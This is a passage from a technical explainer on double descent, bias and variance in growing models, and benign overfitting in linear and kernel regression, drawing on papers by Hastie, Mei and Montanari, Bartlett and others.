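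As in the regression case, the model used the first $p$ of a longer list of features. When every feature was equally useful, the best model size was past the threshold at every signal strength Deng and colleagues plotted. They also tried diminishing returns, where the omitted features held a share $(1+p/n)^{-\gamma}$ of the signal. The best size was still past the threshold in their main example, with $\gamma = 2$, but could be below it with $\gamma = 5$. With diminishing returns, the error past the threshold could also fall and then rise again. A standard margin-based bound on the error does not predict this second U-shape, because its margin measure changes in only one direction as the model grows.

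### Signal along the dominant directions

So far, all features have had the same variance. In real data, some directions vary much more than others, and the minimum-norm solution favours those directions because a small weight there has a large effect on the prediction. Suppose the first of two features is typically ten times as large as the second, and the only training example has features (10, 1) and label 10. The minimum-norm weights are about 0.99 and 0.10. If the label is the first feature, these weights are nearly right. For a new input of (10, −1), the model predicts 9.8 and the correct answer is 10. If the label is instead ten times the second feature, the training example is the same, so the weights and prediction are too, but the correct answer is −10.

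Hastie and colleagues derived the error for correlated features with unequal variances. The error depends on how much the data vary in each direction and how much of the signal lies there. When the signal is spread evenly over the directions, the error curve resembles the one for uncorrelated features with equal variances. When the signal lies along the directions of greatest variance, the minimum-norm solution can recover it from few examples, and the error can keep falling as the model grows without limit.

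Their example has $d$ hidden variables, such as the few underlying quantities to which a large set of imprecise instruments responds. For example $i$, with hidden variables $z_i$, the label and the $j$-th feature are

$$y_i = \theta\cdot z_i + \xi_i, \qquad x_{ij} = w_j\cdot z_i + u_{ij},$$

where $\xi_i$ is label noise and $u_{ij}$ is measurement error, with as much variance as the informative part of the feature. Each new feature is another noisy view of the same hidden variables. The data have variance $1 + p/d$ along the $d$ directions that reflect those variables and variance 1 along all others. With 20 hidden variables and 2,000 features, the ratio is 101 to 1, and all the signal that the features can reveal lies in the 20 dominant directions.

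A short calculation shows what happens as $p$ grows. The minimum-norm solution depends on the matrix $XX^\top$, whose entries multiply the features of two examples together and add up the products. The measurement errors of two different examples are unrelated, so their products nearly cancel. Each example's errors multiplied by themselves add up to about $p$. If $Z$ holds the hidden variables of the training examples, then for large $p$

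$$XX^\top \approx \frac{p}{d}\,\big(ZZ^\top + d\,I\big).$$

The matrix in brackets also appears in ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of $d$. In the limit, a model with far more parameters than examples therefore makes the same predictions as a regularised model with only $d$ parameters. With 400 examples and 20 hidden variables, the penalty shrinks the estimated weights by about 5%. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations with 20 hidden variables, error fell steadily past the threshold, as their formula predicted, and approached its lowest value as the number of features went to infinity.

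The built-in penalty also explains why they found that the best explicit ridge penalty far past the threshold was zero, even when the labels were noisy. For independent hidden variables, the best penalty is $d$ divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. If that ratio is above 1, the measurement errors already regularise more than is ideal, and any further penalty makes predictions worse.

### Random features

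A network with a random, fixed first layer behaves much like the hidden-variable model. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the network's exact error in the limit where the input dimension $d$, the number of examples $n$ and the number of random features $N$ all grow in fixed proportion. Here, unlike in the equal-features formula, $N$ can increase without changing the inputs or the true answer.

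As the ridge penalty approaches zero, squared bias and variance both go to infinity at $N = n$, and both fall steadily as $N$ grows beyond it. The peak therefore appears even when the labels contain no noise. In the cases Mei and Montanari plotted, error at any fixed penalty was lowest when $N$ was very large. They attributed the advantage of very wide models to the steady fall in bias, whereas in the equal-features formula bias rises past the threshold.

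Splitting each first-layer unit's output into parts shows the link with hidden variables. For a normally distributed input, the output is the sum of a constant, a linear part with slope $\mu_1$ and a nonlinear remainder with variance $\mu_*^2$. In high dimensions, the remainders of different units behave like independent measurement errors, so each unit is a noisy measurement of the same inputs. With many units, this noise acts as a ridge penalty of $d\mu_*^2/\mu_1^2$, which Mei and Montanari called "self-induced" regularisation.

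They proved that very wide networks have a critical signal-to-noise ratio. Above it, the best explicit penalty is vanishingly small, so a network that fits its training data almost exactly is optimal. Below it, some explicit regularisation helps. Their formula for the critical ratio simplifies to $\mu_1^2/\mu_*^2$, the point at which the self-induced penalty equals the ideal one. For the ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, the ratio is about 2.75.

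When $n$ and $N$ are proportional to $d$, random-features regression can learn only the linear part of the true answer. The nonlinear part acts as noise and lowers the theorem's signal-to-noise ratio, so a problem with perfectly clean labels can still fall below the critical ratio.

### When infinite size and near-zero training error are optimal

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, extended the result on size to a much wider range of data. They showed that in random-features regression with the best ridge penalty, adding features or examples never raises test error, and lowers it whenever the features can capture any of the signal, so an infinitely wide model is best. They explained this by treating a finite set of random features as a noisy approximation to an infinite set, which improves with every new feature.

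The result differs from that of the misspecified model, in which tuned ridge regression did best near the threshold, because the two models add different kinds of features. Simon and colleagues drew all features at random from the same distribution, so a late one is as informative as an early one. In the misspecified model, later features had the same variance as the first but carried less and less signal.

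The theorem depends on an error formula that Simon and colleagues derived without full rigour, by treating the components of the data as independent and normally distributed. They tested the formula on random ReLU features trained on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its predictions closely matched the measured errors.

Their second result concerns how closely an infinitely wide model should fit its training data. They ranked the directions in feature space by variance and assumed that the variance along the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ and the squared signal as $i^{-\beta}$. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the signal in the dominant directions. They measured noise relative to the error that the signal alone would leave, with no noise and no penalty, and called this $\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2$. For large $n$, the best ratio of training error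 to test error is zero if and only if

$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 \le \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1.8$, for example, the model should fit the training labels exactly as long as the noise variance is at most 40% of the error due to unlearned signal. The condition fails if the signal falls off more slowly than the variance, but if the difference is small, the best training error is still close to zero. With no noise and $\alpha = 1.5$, the best training error is about 2% of the test error if $\beta = 1.4$, and 25% if $\beta = 1.2$.

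Simon and colleagues called overfitting "obligatory" when the condition holds, because any other training error gives worse predictions. The minimum increase in test error that they prove is modest, though. With $\alpha = 1.5$, if zero training error would be best, a model whose training error is a quarter of its test error has a test error at least 2.8% above the optimum. For overfitting to help, the noise must also shrink along with the unlearned signal as data accumulate. If the noise stays fixed, it eventually outweighs the unlearned signal, and fitting it makes predictions worse.

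They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs, using a method equivalent to a certain infinitely wide convolutional network. On all three, test error was lowest when training error was close to zero. When they added label noise, test error was lowest at a training error above zero, as the theory predicts. These image collections are relatively clean, so the first result may not hold for noisy data.

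### Which exact fit training selects

All these results assume a particular choice among the exact fits, and a different choice can make a large model predict badly. For example, many polynomials of degree nine pass through the three points on the line $y = x$ at $x = -1$, 0 and 1. If the features are a constant and the plain powers $x, x^2, \dots, x^9$, the minimum-norm solution gives each of the five odd powers a weight of 1/5, because the points only require those weights to add up to 1, and equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. At $x = 0.5$, this solution predicts 0.13 instead of 0.5.

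If we now divide each power by its degree, the features become $x, x^2/2, x^3/3$ and so on. The model can express the same polynomials as before, but a high power now needs a larger weight to have the same effect. The minimum-norm solution puts most of its weight on $x$ and predicts 0.44. At degree 99, the predictions are 0.01 with the plain powers and 0.42 with the rescaled ones. Rescaling the features is equivalent to keeping the plain powers, with coefficients $c_k$, and minimising $\sum k^2c_k^2$ instead of $\sum c_k^2$.

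The same issue arose with a popular illustration of double descent. *Deep Double Descent* fitted polynomials to noisy points from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree about 20 swung wildly between the points, while one of degree 1,000, trained by gradient descent, stayed close to the true curve. The fits used Legendre polynomials, which in their standard form become smaller on average as the degree rises. A reader rescaled them to equal average size and found that the high-degree fit overfitted badly.

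Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the test at degree 10,000 and got a fairly smooth curve with narrow spikes. Its test error was still much lower than that of the degree-20 fit. The second descent therefore still occurred after the rescaling, but the close match to the true curve had depended on a built-in preference for low degrees. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also attributes this preference to the standard scaling combined with gradient descent, and varies its strength by changing the scaling.

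General guarantees for polynomials are much weaker than the picture suggests. For plain powers, *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (2026) proves that suitable minimum-norm fits of very high degree predict better than a constant function, but it does not compare them with the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data.

Gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in linear regression without any explicit instruction to keep the weights small. With step size $t$, each step changes the weights from $w$ to

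$$w + t\,X^\top(Y - Xw).$$

Each training step changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero never gain a component perpendicular to all of those inputs. Any two exact fits differ only by such a component, and adding one to a solution that has none makes it longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the steps are small enough to converge, training must therefore end at the exact fit with the shortest weight vector.

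The starting point matters because gradient descent in linear regression goes to the exact fit closest to where it began, as Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. In the earlier case of one training example with features 1 and 1 and the label 2, starting at (5, 1) leads to weights of 3 and −1 instead of the minimum-norm 1 and 1. Consistent with this, Sa-Couto and colleagues found in an experiment that pulling the weights towards a distant point worsened the second descent.

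Gradient descent finds approximately the same solution in the very wide networks that behave like linear regression. But Hastie and colleagues caution that ordinary networks learn their features during training, which could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

Vardi surveys what mathematicians had proved about other networks:

- **Linear networks.** These have several layers but no nonlinear units. When the classes are separable, fully connected ones end up at the same widest-margin boundary as a single layer. If each layer is diagonal, so that it only rescales its inputs one by one, training favours solutions with few nonzero weights. In one such network for regression, very small starting weights lead to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, and very large ones to the fit with the smallest sum of squares.
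- **ReLU networks for classification.** In many of these, the direction of the weights converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin. That point need not be the best solution, even among its neighbours. The survey found no comparable understanding of networks with connections that skip layers.
- **ReLU networks for regression.** Even for a single unit, no formula in the weights has its minimum at the solution that gradient descent selects, apart from trivial ones. The solution's length is at most twice that of the shortest exact fit.

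The linear results therefore do not determine the best size for an ordinary network. For models where theory or direct calculation gives an answer, the best sizes are as follows.

| Setting | Where the best size lies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Equal features, with every relevant one in the model | Below the threshold | Small models already have no bias, and extra features only dilute the signal |
| Misspecified regression, signal-to-noise ratio of 1 or less | Below the threshold, possibly at zero parameters | No overparameterised model beats predicting zero |
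| Misspecified regression, higher ratio, little signal missing at the threshold | Below the threshold | A few features capture most of the signal at low variance |
| Misspecified regression, higher ratio, much signal missing at the threshold | Past the threshold, at a finite size | Small models treat missing signal as noise, and variance falls past the peak |
| Misspecified regression with tuned ridge, in the plotted example with $a = 2$ | Near the threshold | The penalty controls variance, while later features carry little signal |
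| Linear classification with missing features | Past the separability threshold if later features stay useful; otherwise it can be below | Extra features recover missing signal, and training selects a wide margin |
| Many noisy views of a few hidden variables | At infinite size | Measurement errors average out, and the signal lies in the dominant directions |
| Random features with a fixed or vanishing penalty | At very large width in the plotted cases | Bias and variance both fall past the threshold when the penalty vanishes |
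| Random features with tuned ridge | At infinite width | Each feature improves the approximation to the ideal model |
| High-degree polynomials through the three points on $y = x$ | At low degree; degree 99 is far worse with plain powers but nearly as good as degree nine with rescaled ones | The scaling determines which exact fit has the smallest norm |

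## What happens to bias and variance separately as a model grows?

In most of the networks that researchers have measured, bias falls as the network gets wider, while variance first rises and then falls. Test error alone cannot show this, because it can fall while variance rises, as long as bias falls faster. For example, boosting builds a predictor by adding simple models one at a time, and its variance keeps growing, ever more slowly, even though its test error often just falls (Bühlmann and Yu, 2003, cited in Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018, *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*).

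### Measuring variance by retraining

Researchers measure variance by training the same kind of model on many training sets and recording how much the predictions differ. Measuring bias also requires the true average answer, which nobody knows for real data. Researchers usually substitute the test label, which adds any label noise to the measured bias.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, measured bias and variance separately for small networks with one hidden layer. They took 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people and made them harder to read by flipping each pixel between black and white with probability 0.2. They kept half the digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other half, usually 50 sets for each network size. They reported that "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units".

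Their plot does not support the claim about variance. Neal pointed out that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of network sizes, which ends at 24 hidden units. Variance also falls in one of their experiments on artificial data, in networks with only 7 to 15 units.

The digit experiment is hard to interpret for two reasons. Geman and colleagues stopped training each network when its total error was lowest, and stopping early reduces variance, so regularisation changed with network size. The larger networks were also overparameterised. Each hidden unit had 267 weights, and each network had to match 2,000 numbers in training (ten outputs for each of 200 digits). By the count that Belkin and colleagues later used, the interpolation threshold was at seven or eight hidden units, about where variance began to fall. This match is weak evidence at best, since networks stopped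 early may not have fitted their data exactly. In the artificial-data experiment, the same count gives a threshold of about 25 units, beyond the range tested, so crossing the threshold cannot explain the fall in variance there.

Neal and colleagues repeated the measurement on much wider networks, again with one hidden layer. They made 50 training sets by sampling at random with replacement from a single one, a method called the bootstrap, and trained a network on each. They used no weight decay and generally kept training long after the networks classified every training example correctly. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both bias and variance fell as width increased. The same happened with only 100 MNIST images, where high variance should be hardest to avoid. They also trained 100 networks at each width on 80 noisy points from a sine wave, and the fitted curves became more alike as the width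 rose from 15 to 1,000 and then 10,000.

With 100 images, bias fell steadily only when they tuned the step size separately for each width. Bootstrap sets also overlap, since each contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times. The spread they measured therefore only approximates the variance over fresh training sets. Some of their graphs showed a hump in variance among the smaller networks, but they concentrated on the larger ones.

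### Falling bias and a hump in variance

That hump is the main finding of Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. They split the training data at random into non-overlapping parts, which for CIFAR-10 were two halves of 25,000 images, and trained one network on each. Half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance. If one network gives a class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, the estimate for that output is $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$. They averaged over three random splits, which took six networks for each width, and subtracted the variance from the test error to get the squared bias.

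The main experiment used ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, trained on squared error with weight decay. The network's width was varied by changing the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, from an eighth to four times the usual number. As the network widened, squared bias fell steadily. Variance rose to a peak and then fell, but it was small compared with the bias, so test error fell throughout.

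Yang and colleagues found the same two patterns with two other image architectures, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and with different amounts of data and weight decay. They also found them in networks with one hidden layer, using 10,000 images from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They then divided the data in two and estimated bias and variance on each part. The two estimates differed on average by 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance, so the hump is unlikely to be an accident of sampling.

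They also tried cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. A generalised form of the bias-variance identity splits this loss into bias and variance too. Their estimates for it were less reliable, overstating bias and understating variance, but the curves had the same shapes.

When bias falls as a model grows and variance rises and then falls, their sum can follow three different curves. In this invented example, bias is the same in all three cases and only the scale of the variance changes.

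| Width | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Total if variance is 6 times as large | Total if variance is 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 46 | 60 |
| 2 | 24 | 2 | 26 | 36 | 64 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 96 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 16 | 30 |
| Shape | Falls | Rises, then falls | Monotone improvement | Double descent | Single hump |

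Error rises only where variance grows faster than bias shrinks. Between widths 2 and 3, bias falls by 8 and variance rises by 2, so a peak appears only if the variance is multiplied by more than 4. Between widths 1 and 2, bias falls by 16 and variance rises by 1, so multiplying the variance by more than 16 also removes the first descent and leaves a single hump.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the most common outcome was that total error fell steadily as the model grew. They saw double descent when they added label noise by giving each training label a fixed probability of being replaced with a random class. More noise raised the variance until its peak outweighed the fall in bias. Total error had a single hump when they trained ResNet34 on 10,000 images with cross-entropy loss. Their account explains why double descent in modern image networks sometimes appears only with added label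 noise, because the hump in variance is otherwise often too small to show in the total error.

All of these results concern width. When Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, the deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance, as the classical trade-off predicts. But variance differed by only about 0.01 and bias fell by more, so test error usually improved. At large widths, the 50-layer network instead had slightly higher bias than the others, which Yang and colleagues attributed to difficulty in training it. Neal and colleagues also found that variance changed differently with depth than with width.

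### Where the variance comes from

Variance can have a hump even with unlimited, noise-free training data. Yang and colleagues proved this for a linear random-feature network, whose first layer turns $d$ inputs into $p$ random combinations of them. With far more examples than inputs and almost no ridge penalty, the network learns everything that its $p$ combinations can express and misses the rest. If the total signal is 1 and $\gamma = p/d$ is at most 1, their result can be written as

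$$\underbrace{1-\gamma}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\gamma(1-\gamma)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The error is the share of the signal that the first layer discards. Averaged over many random first layers, the prediction is $\gamma$ times the right answer, and the squared bias is the square of the gap between the two. Variance peaks at $p = d/2$ and falls to zero at $p = d$. This peak comes entirely from the randomness of the first layer, not from interpolation or the choice of training examples.

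The word "variance" can refer to the effects of several random choices. Sampling determines which inputs are in the training set, label noise alters their labels, and initialisation sets the random starting weights, or the fixed first layer in a random-feature model. If a researcher doesn't average over one of these sources, its effects can be counted as bias. For example, Mei and Montanari found that squared bias goes to infinity at the interpolation threshold in random-feature models, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it falls steadily. Mei and Montanari averaged only over label noise, so their bias includes the effects of the particular training inputs and first layer.

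Linear regression has the same ambiguity. With 100 examples, 1,000 equal features and a signal strength of 5, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives a squared bias of 4.5, because it holds the training inputs fixed. If we also average over the inputs, the squared bias is 4.05 and the other 0.45 counts as variance, so the total error is the same.

Neal and colleagues divided the variance of their networks' predictions into two parts. Variance due to optimisation is how much predictions vary between random starts on the same training set, averaged over training sets. Variance due to sampling is how much the predictions, once averaged over starts, vary between training sets. To measure both, they trained 100 networks at each width, with ten starts on each of ten training sets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, variance due to optimisation fell as overparameterised networks grew wider, while variance due to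 sampling rose slowly and levelled off.

These names can mislead, because two sources can have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose the right answer is 0 and a model makes the following predictions, depending on its training set and its random start:

| | Start 1 | Start 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training set A | +1 | −1 |
| Training set B | −1 | +1 |

The total variance is 1, and all of it comes from the *interaction* between sampling and initialisation. Neither source has an effect of its own, because averaging over starts gives 0 for both training sets, and averaging over training sets gives 0 for both starts. We would therefore attribute all the variance to initialisation if we averaged over starts first, and to sampling if we averaged over training sets first.

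Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proposed a split that treats the sources alike. For a prediction $h$ that depends on the training data $D$ and the starting parameters $P$, it is

$$V_D = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid D]\big), \qquad V_P = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid P]\big), \qquad V_{PD} = \operatorname{Var}(h) - V_D - V_P.$$

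Each of the first two terms is the effect of one source after averaging over the other, and the third is their interaction. In the example above, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1. Dividing the data further into inputs and label noise gives three sources and seven terms, one for each source, one for each pair and one for all three together. Adlam and Pennington proved that this is the only split that treats the sources symmetrically and adds up correctly for every subset of them.

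They then calculated all seven terms for random-feature regression in the limit of large models and datasets. With no ridge penalty, bias never rises as the model widens, and it stays finite at the threshold. The only two terms that go to infinity there are the interaction of sampling with initialisation and the interaction of all three sources. The first accounts for the peak that Mei and Montanari found even without label noise, and label noise raises the peak by adding the second.

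This fits the explanation that small singular values cause the peak. In a random-feature model, the feature matrix depends on both the training inputs and the first layer, so changing either can alter which directions the data barely cover. Ordinary linear regression has no random first layer. If it also includes every relevant feature, the peak occurs only when the labels are noisy, and the term that becomes infinite is the interaction between the noise and the inputs.

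d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, had reached what looks like a different conclusion for the same kind of model. They attributed the peak entirely to label noise and initialisation. In their calculation, sampling variance and bias both stay finite at the threshold and are constant beyond it when the ridge penalty is close to zero, so the second descent comes only from the other two parts.

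The difference comes from the order in which they removed the sources. They removed label noise first and counted every effect involving it as noise variance. They removed initialisation next, so its interaction with sampling counted as initialisation variance, and only the effect of sampling on its own was left. If they had removed sampling before initialisation, the same infinite interaction would have counted as sampling variance, and initialisation would not have appeared to cause the peak. Their split correctly describes how much predictions from a given training set depend on initialisation, but it does not show that initialisation alone causes the peak, since averaging over either initialisation or sampling removes the interaction.

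d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested their result on five-layer networks, using a simplified version of CIFAR-10 with ten numbers per image and two classes. They averaged the predictions of 20 networks with different starts, which removes most of the variance that depends on initialisation. When they kept the weights close to their starting values, the remaining error was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as in the random-feature model. When they let the weights move further, it dipped near the threshold and then rose as the networks widened. The constant bias and sampling variance of the random-feature model may therefore not carry over to networks that learn their own features.

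Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, independently used a symmetric split like Adlam and Pennington's on two-layer networks with a random first layer. They also found that the interaction between sampling and initialisation can dominate the variance near the threshold, and showed that the results of a sequential split depend on its order. For linear networks with the best ridge penalty, they showed that variance need not have a hump. They kept $p/d$, the ratio of hidden units to inputs, fixed and increased the number of inputs per training example. Variance rose and then fell if $p/d$ was at least one half, but fell throughout if it was smaller.

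### Measurements on recent language models

Training a large language model many times on separate datasets takes a lot of compute, and two recent studies measured narrower kinds of variation. Neither tested whether variance over training sets rises and then falls as the model grows. The best direct evidence for that pattern is still from the 2020 experiments on image classifiers.

*PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of language models of several sizes, with different starting weights and different groupings of the training text into batches. Performance was largely stable across the runs and followed predictable trends with model size. This suggests that these random differences have little effect on average scores, but the variance in the bias-variance identity also includes the effect of drawing a different training set. Average scores can also hide differences in individual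 predictions, since two models can each get 70% of questions right but miss different ones.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made their main measurements by giving a model the same question at least 30 times without retraining it. They divided its error into bias, a consistent tendency towards particular wrong answers, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts. In multiple-choice tests, they also randomly changed the worked examples shown before the question. They noted that the classical definition averages over training runs instead.

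Qwen3 is a family of language models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a comparison of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Variance's share can rise even when variance itself falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance falls from 2 to 1, variance's share grows from 20% to 33%.

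Hägele and colleagues also trained their own transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple mathematical function. As these networks grew, variance came to make up most of their error.

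## Which models can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well?

A model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well if each wrong label changes its predictions only very close to that training example, or only along directions of feature space in which new inputs barely vary. Training error is zero for every model that fits the labels exactly, so it cannot be used to check whether a model meets this condition.

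*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compared five classifiers on an artificial task. Each input has one useful feature with eight possible values and 16 random binary features unrelated to the label. The correct label depends on whether the useful feature is in the upper or lower half of its values. Noise flips 15% of labels on average, so even the best possible classifier is wrong on 15% of new examples. All five classifiers fitted about 99.9% of the 4,096 noisy training labels, but their excess errors, meaning their error rates above that 15%, differed by a factor of more than 100.

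| Classifier | Excess error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| One nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou designed the memorise-and-smooth classifier as an illustration. It stores the training examples and, for any input among them, returns the stored label, even if it is wrong. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the useful feature. The wrong labels therefore almost never change its prediction for a new input. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the same labels but copies one of them for each new input, so it repeats wrong labels in its predictions. Memorise-and-smooth is unrealistic because it has to be told which feature is useful, but the random forest came close to it by averaging many trees.

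### Three types of overfitting

In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), Mallinar, Simon and colleagues classified learning methods by what happens to their excess error as the number of examples $n$ grows while the noise level stays the same. Overfitting is *benign* if excess error goes to zero, *tempered* if it goes to a positive constant, and *catastrophic* if it goes to the worst possible level. For squared error, that level is infinity. For classification with $K$ equally common classes, it is the error of random guessing, $1 - 1/K$.

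Simple methods provide an example of each type:

- **Benign.** Predict a weighted average of all the training labels, with weights that go to infinity as the distance to a training example goes to zero. For suitable weights, the curve passes through every noisy point, but a short distance away it averages many labels. It looks like the true function with narrow spikes.
- **Tempered.** One nearest neighbour copies a single noisy label however much data there is. If noise flips 10% of labels, its prediction disagrees with a new label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens 18% of the time instead of the best possible 10%.
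- **Catastrophic.** A polynomial of degree $n-1$ through $n$ noisy points swings more and more wildly between them as $n$ grows. Models at the peak of double descent also belong here.

### How linear regression can hide noise

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm solution fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. The answer depends mainly on the covariance matrix of the features, which is $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ for features with mean zero. Its eigenvectors are directions in feature space, and each *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along one of them. By convention, the eigenvalues are numbered from largest to smallest.

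Suppose the data have variance 1 along $k$ strong directions and a small variance $\epsilon$ along each of $N$ weak ones, where $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$. Each training example's weak features then have a sum of squares of about $N\epsilon$, and the weak feature vectors of different examples are almost at right angles. To fit a noise term $e_i$ in the label of example $i$, training can therefore add $e_i/(N\epsilon)$ times that example's weak features to the weights. This changes the prediction for example $i$ by about $e_i$ and hardly changes the predictions for the other training examples.

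For a new input, the effect is small. The added weights have a sum of squares of $e_i^2/(N\epsilon)$, and the new input has variance $\epsilon$ in each weak direction, so the squared error they cause averages $e_i^2/N$. Over all $n$ examples, this comes to $n\sigma^2/N$. Noise also affects the weights on the strong directions, as in ordinary regression with $k$ features, which adds about $k\sigma^2/n$. The total is

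$$\text{excess error from noise} \approx \sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{N}\right).$$

The weak directions also shrink the weights on the strong directions, multiplying them by about $n/(n+N\epsilon)$. Together they act as a ridge penalty of $N\epsilon$, just as the measurement errors did in Hastie and colleagues' hidden-variable model. The total variance of the weak directions must therefore be small compared with $n$, or the model fails to capture the signal.

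Real eigenvalues rarely divide so neatly into strong and weak. Bartlett and colleagues handled the general case with two *effective ranks*, which measure how many directions are left, in effect, after removing the $k$ strongest:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining eigenvalues are $m$ equal numbers, the ranks $r_k$ and $R_k$ are both $m$. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, halving without end, $r_k$ is 2 and $R_k$ is 3, because almost all the variance is in the first few directions.

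Now let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $b$ is a fixed constant. This is the point at which the remaining directions are numerous enough to absorb the noise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the excess error from noise is then, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

which has the same form as the two-level estimate. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain fraction of $n$, the excess error is instead at least a constant times $\sigma^2$. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as $n$ grows:

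$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0.$$

The first condition limits the total variance, so that training doesn't shrink the signal away. The second requires far fewer strong directions than examples. The third requires far more weak directions than examples, with variances that are not too unequal. The few strong directions then carry the signal, and the many weak ones absorb the noise. Part of the true answer may also lie along the weak directions, but missing that part adds little error because the features vary so little there.

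The proof assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables that rarely take extreme values. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) derives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting that also allows features with frequent extreme values, so the rarity of extreme values is not essential.

### A spectrum that passes and one that fails

Take ten eigenvalues of 1 and $n^2$ eigenvalues of $1/n^2$. The weak directions have a total variance of 1, so $r_0 = 11$, and $r_k$ stays at or below 11 until all ten strong directions are gone. At that point, $n^2$ equal eigenvalues remain, and both effective ranks jump to $n^2$. So $k^* = 10$ for large $n$, and the excess error from noise is about

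$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{10}{n} + \frac{n}{n^2}\right) = \frac{11\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With 1,000 examples this is about 1% of the noise variance, and all three ratios go to zero. The spectrum passes.

Now let $\lambda_i = 1/i^2$. After removing the first $k$ eigenvalues, the rest add up to about $1/k$ and the largest of them is about $1/k^2$, so $r_k$ is about $k$. It reaches $bn$ only when $k$ is about $bn$, so $k^*$ grows in proportion to $n$. This spectrum therefore fails the condition that $k^*/n$ go to zero. The variances fall too steadily to leave many weak directions, and much of the noise ends up in directions along which new inputs vary.

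If the spectrum is infinite and does not change with $n$, very few spectra allow benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues considered eigenvalues of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$ and proved that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$, when the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough for the total variance to be finite. Even then, the excess error falls slowly. With $\beta = 2$, their formula makes it proportional to $1/\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

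A much wider range of spectra allows benign overfitting if the number of features is finite but grows faster than $n$. For example, the main eigenvalues can fall exponentially if every direction also has the same small extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regarded this as the typical case of benign overfitting.

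Adding a few strong directions to a benign spectrum does little harm, since each adds only about $\sigma^2/n$ to the test error. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) shows more generally that changes confined to a limited number of directions can make benign interpolation harmful only if that number is proportional to $n$. A single gradient step can change a neural network's features in this way.

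### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Bartlett and colleagues' conditions identify benign overfitting but don't distinguish tempered from catastrophic overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues drew that distinction for *kernel regression*, which predicts with a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training examples, as measured by a formula called the kernel. With no ridge penalty, kernel regression is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on a list of features, often infinite, that the kernel defines, so it also has a spectrum of eigenvalues.

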